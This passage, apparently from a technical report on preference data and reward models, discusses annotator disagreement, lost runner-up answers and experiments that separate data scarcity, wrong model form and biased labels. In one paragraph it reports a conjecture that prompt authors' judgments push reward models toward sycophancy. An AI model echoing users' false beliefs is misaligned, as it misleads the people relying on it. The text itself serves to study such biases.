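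The annotators seem to have read the posts the same way but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain these splits. They had also marked the words that justified their labels, and in 73% of the pairs who disagreed about hateful versus offensive, those words overlapped substantially. Some pairs had marked exactly the same words.

The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. One learned from majority labels and one from the proportions of votes. The third learned a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs.

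| | Majority labels | Vote proportions | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy on disputed offensive posts | 45% | 46% | 25% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover the information that majority voting discarded, and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures are doubtful evidence for this, because the "correct" answer on a disputed post is the majority label, so a model that perfectly reproduced the dissenting annotators' views would score badly. Averaging the annotators' outputs also restores the pooling that separate outputs were meant to avoid. The drop in confidence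 is better evidence. The classifier trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its errors on contested posts, because those labels did not distinguish a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote.

Asking for a single best answer can also discard information. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, for which 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are both reasonable answers. The study asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people, and a method that keeps only the winner would discard at least one of those responses.

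Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects how many responses people found acceptable, and isn't by itself evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. The evidence for those comes from the participants' written reasons, where some of them defend a losing response on coherent local or practical grounds.

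Chua and colleagues used a winner-only method, which discards the runner-up, and didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every response, and two responses that people like equally should score about the same. The runner-up is lost later, when training with a weak KL penalty makes the AI system almost always give the higher-scoring response, even if the difference in score is small. Comparison data have a related limitation, because an annotator who is forced to choose can't say that both answers are acceptable, or that neither is.

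Chua and colleagues cite *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, by Ali and colleagues (2026), as showing that the annotators' demographics, the handling of disagreements, the rating scale and the training method can each change how a model behaves. The first three are part of the data, and a developer could alter any of them without changing the reward model's form.

### Tests that separate the causes

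Estimation error, misspecification and biased labels can all produce the same bad answer, but they respond differently when developers change one thing at a time.

| Test | Too few comparisons | Wrong form | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add comparisons of the same kind | Errors shrink | Some error remains | Bias remains |
| Change how often each pair appears | Scores move at random, and less as data grow | Scores move in a consistent direction | Scores barely move |
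| Fit a free pairwise model to the same data | It usually predicts new choices worse | It predicts them better | It predicts them about as well, with the same bias |
| Have other annotators judge the same pairs | Small random changes | The same kind of error recurs | Learned preferences change |

These are the results to expect when only one cause is at work. In practice several causes usually operate together.

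A reward model's loss can stop improving as data are added even when the model is correctly specified, because people's disagreements limit how well any model can predict their preferences. In the running example, the average Bradley-Terry loss settles at 0.56 with unlimited data, while a model with the correct probability for every preference would reach 0.45. A developer who saw only the 0.56 couldn't tell whether it was the best possible. The developer could estimate the lower figure from several votes on each pair, but most datasets have only one vote per pair.

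Pukdee and colleagues ran a clean version of this test by using artificial preferences whose true probabilities they knew. Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using language models' answers, but their simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment couldn't reveal a wrong link function or a missing score.

**Changing the sampling.** Developers can refit the reward model with different weights on the comparisons they already have, so this test needs no new labels. In the running example, raising C's share from 10% to 50% changes B's lead over A from −0.21 to 0.76. Biased labels wouldn't produce such a change if the form were right. For example, if annotators added the same bonus to every long answer's score, the Bradley-Terry model would still fit, and the bonus would appear in the scores whatever the sampling. The test can only detect errors among answers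 already in the data, and it needs enough comparisons to distinguish a real shift from noise.

Researchers have tried versions of it on language models, though mostly with invented preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli's experiment with dogs, cats and birds is only a partial version, because it varied the preference probabilities themselves.

The test with the most direct evidence from language models compares a single-score model with a free pairwise model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench was much smaller with the larger base model. If a single score were the main limitation, we would expect the gap to persist as the base model improved. But RewardBench mostly uses tasks where one answer is clearly better, so it barely tests how the models handle divided opinion. A fairer test would use several votes per pair on contested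 prompts and give both models the same number of parameters.

For linear rewards, developers can check the form without training a second model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure called slack, computed from the given features and comparisons. Slack is zero exactly when a linear reward can respect unanimity and the majority's ranking, and otherwise it measures the shortfall. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest a rougher check of whether the differences between compared answers cluster in a few directions.

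To isolate the effect of the labels, developers would have different people judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues came close to this when they compared a reward model trained on helpfulness judgments with one trained on harmlessness judgments. The two models gave harmful answers very different scores. However, the two sets of judgments also covered different conversations and used different criteria, so the annotators weren't the only thing that changed.

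Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward sycophancy is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to pick the answer that shares it. A developer could test this by sending half of the pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and half to other people, then comparing the reward models trained on each half. At Lambert's price of about a dollar per comparison, 10,000 pairs in each half would cost about $20,000.

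A related test is to train reward models from different base models on the same labelled comparisons. If the reward models favour different values, the difference must come from the base models or from chance in training. Repeating the training with a different random seed would separate these two causes.

All these experiments used models of at most about eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and leading developers publish few details of their preference data. Relabelling also fails to reveal any bias that the new annotators share with the old ones, whatever the model's size. Developers can check the reward model against the right answers to factual questions, but they have no such answers for a divisive question like the one in the running example.
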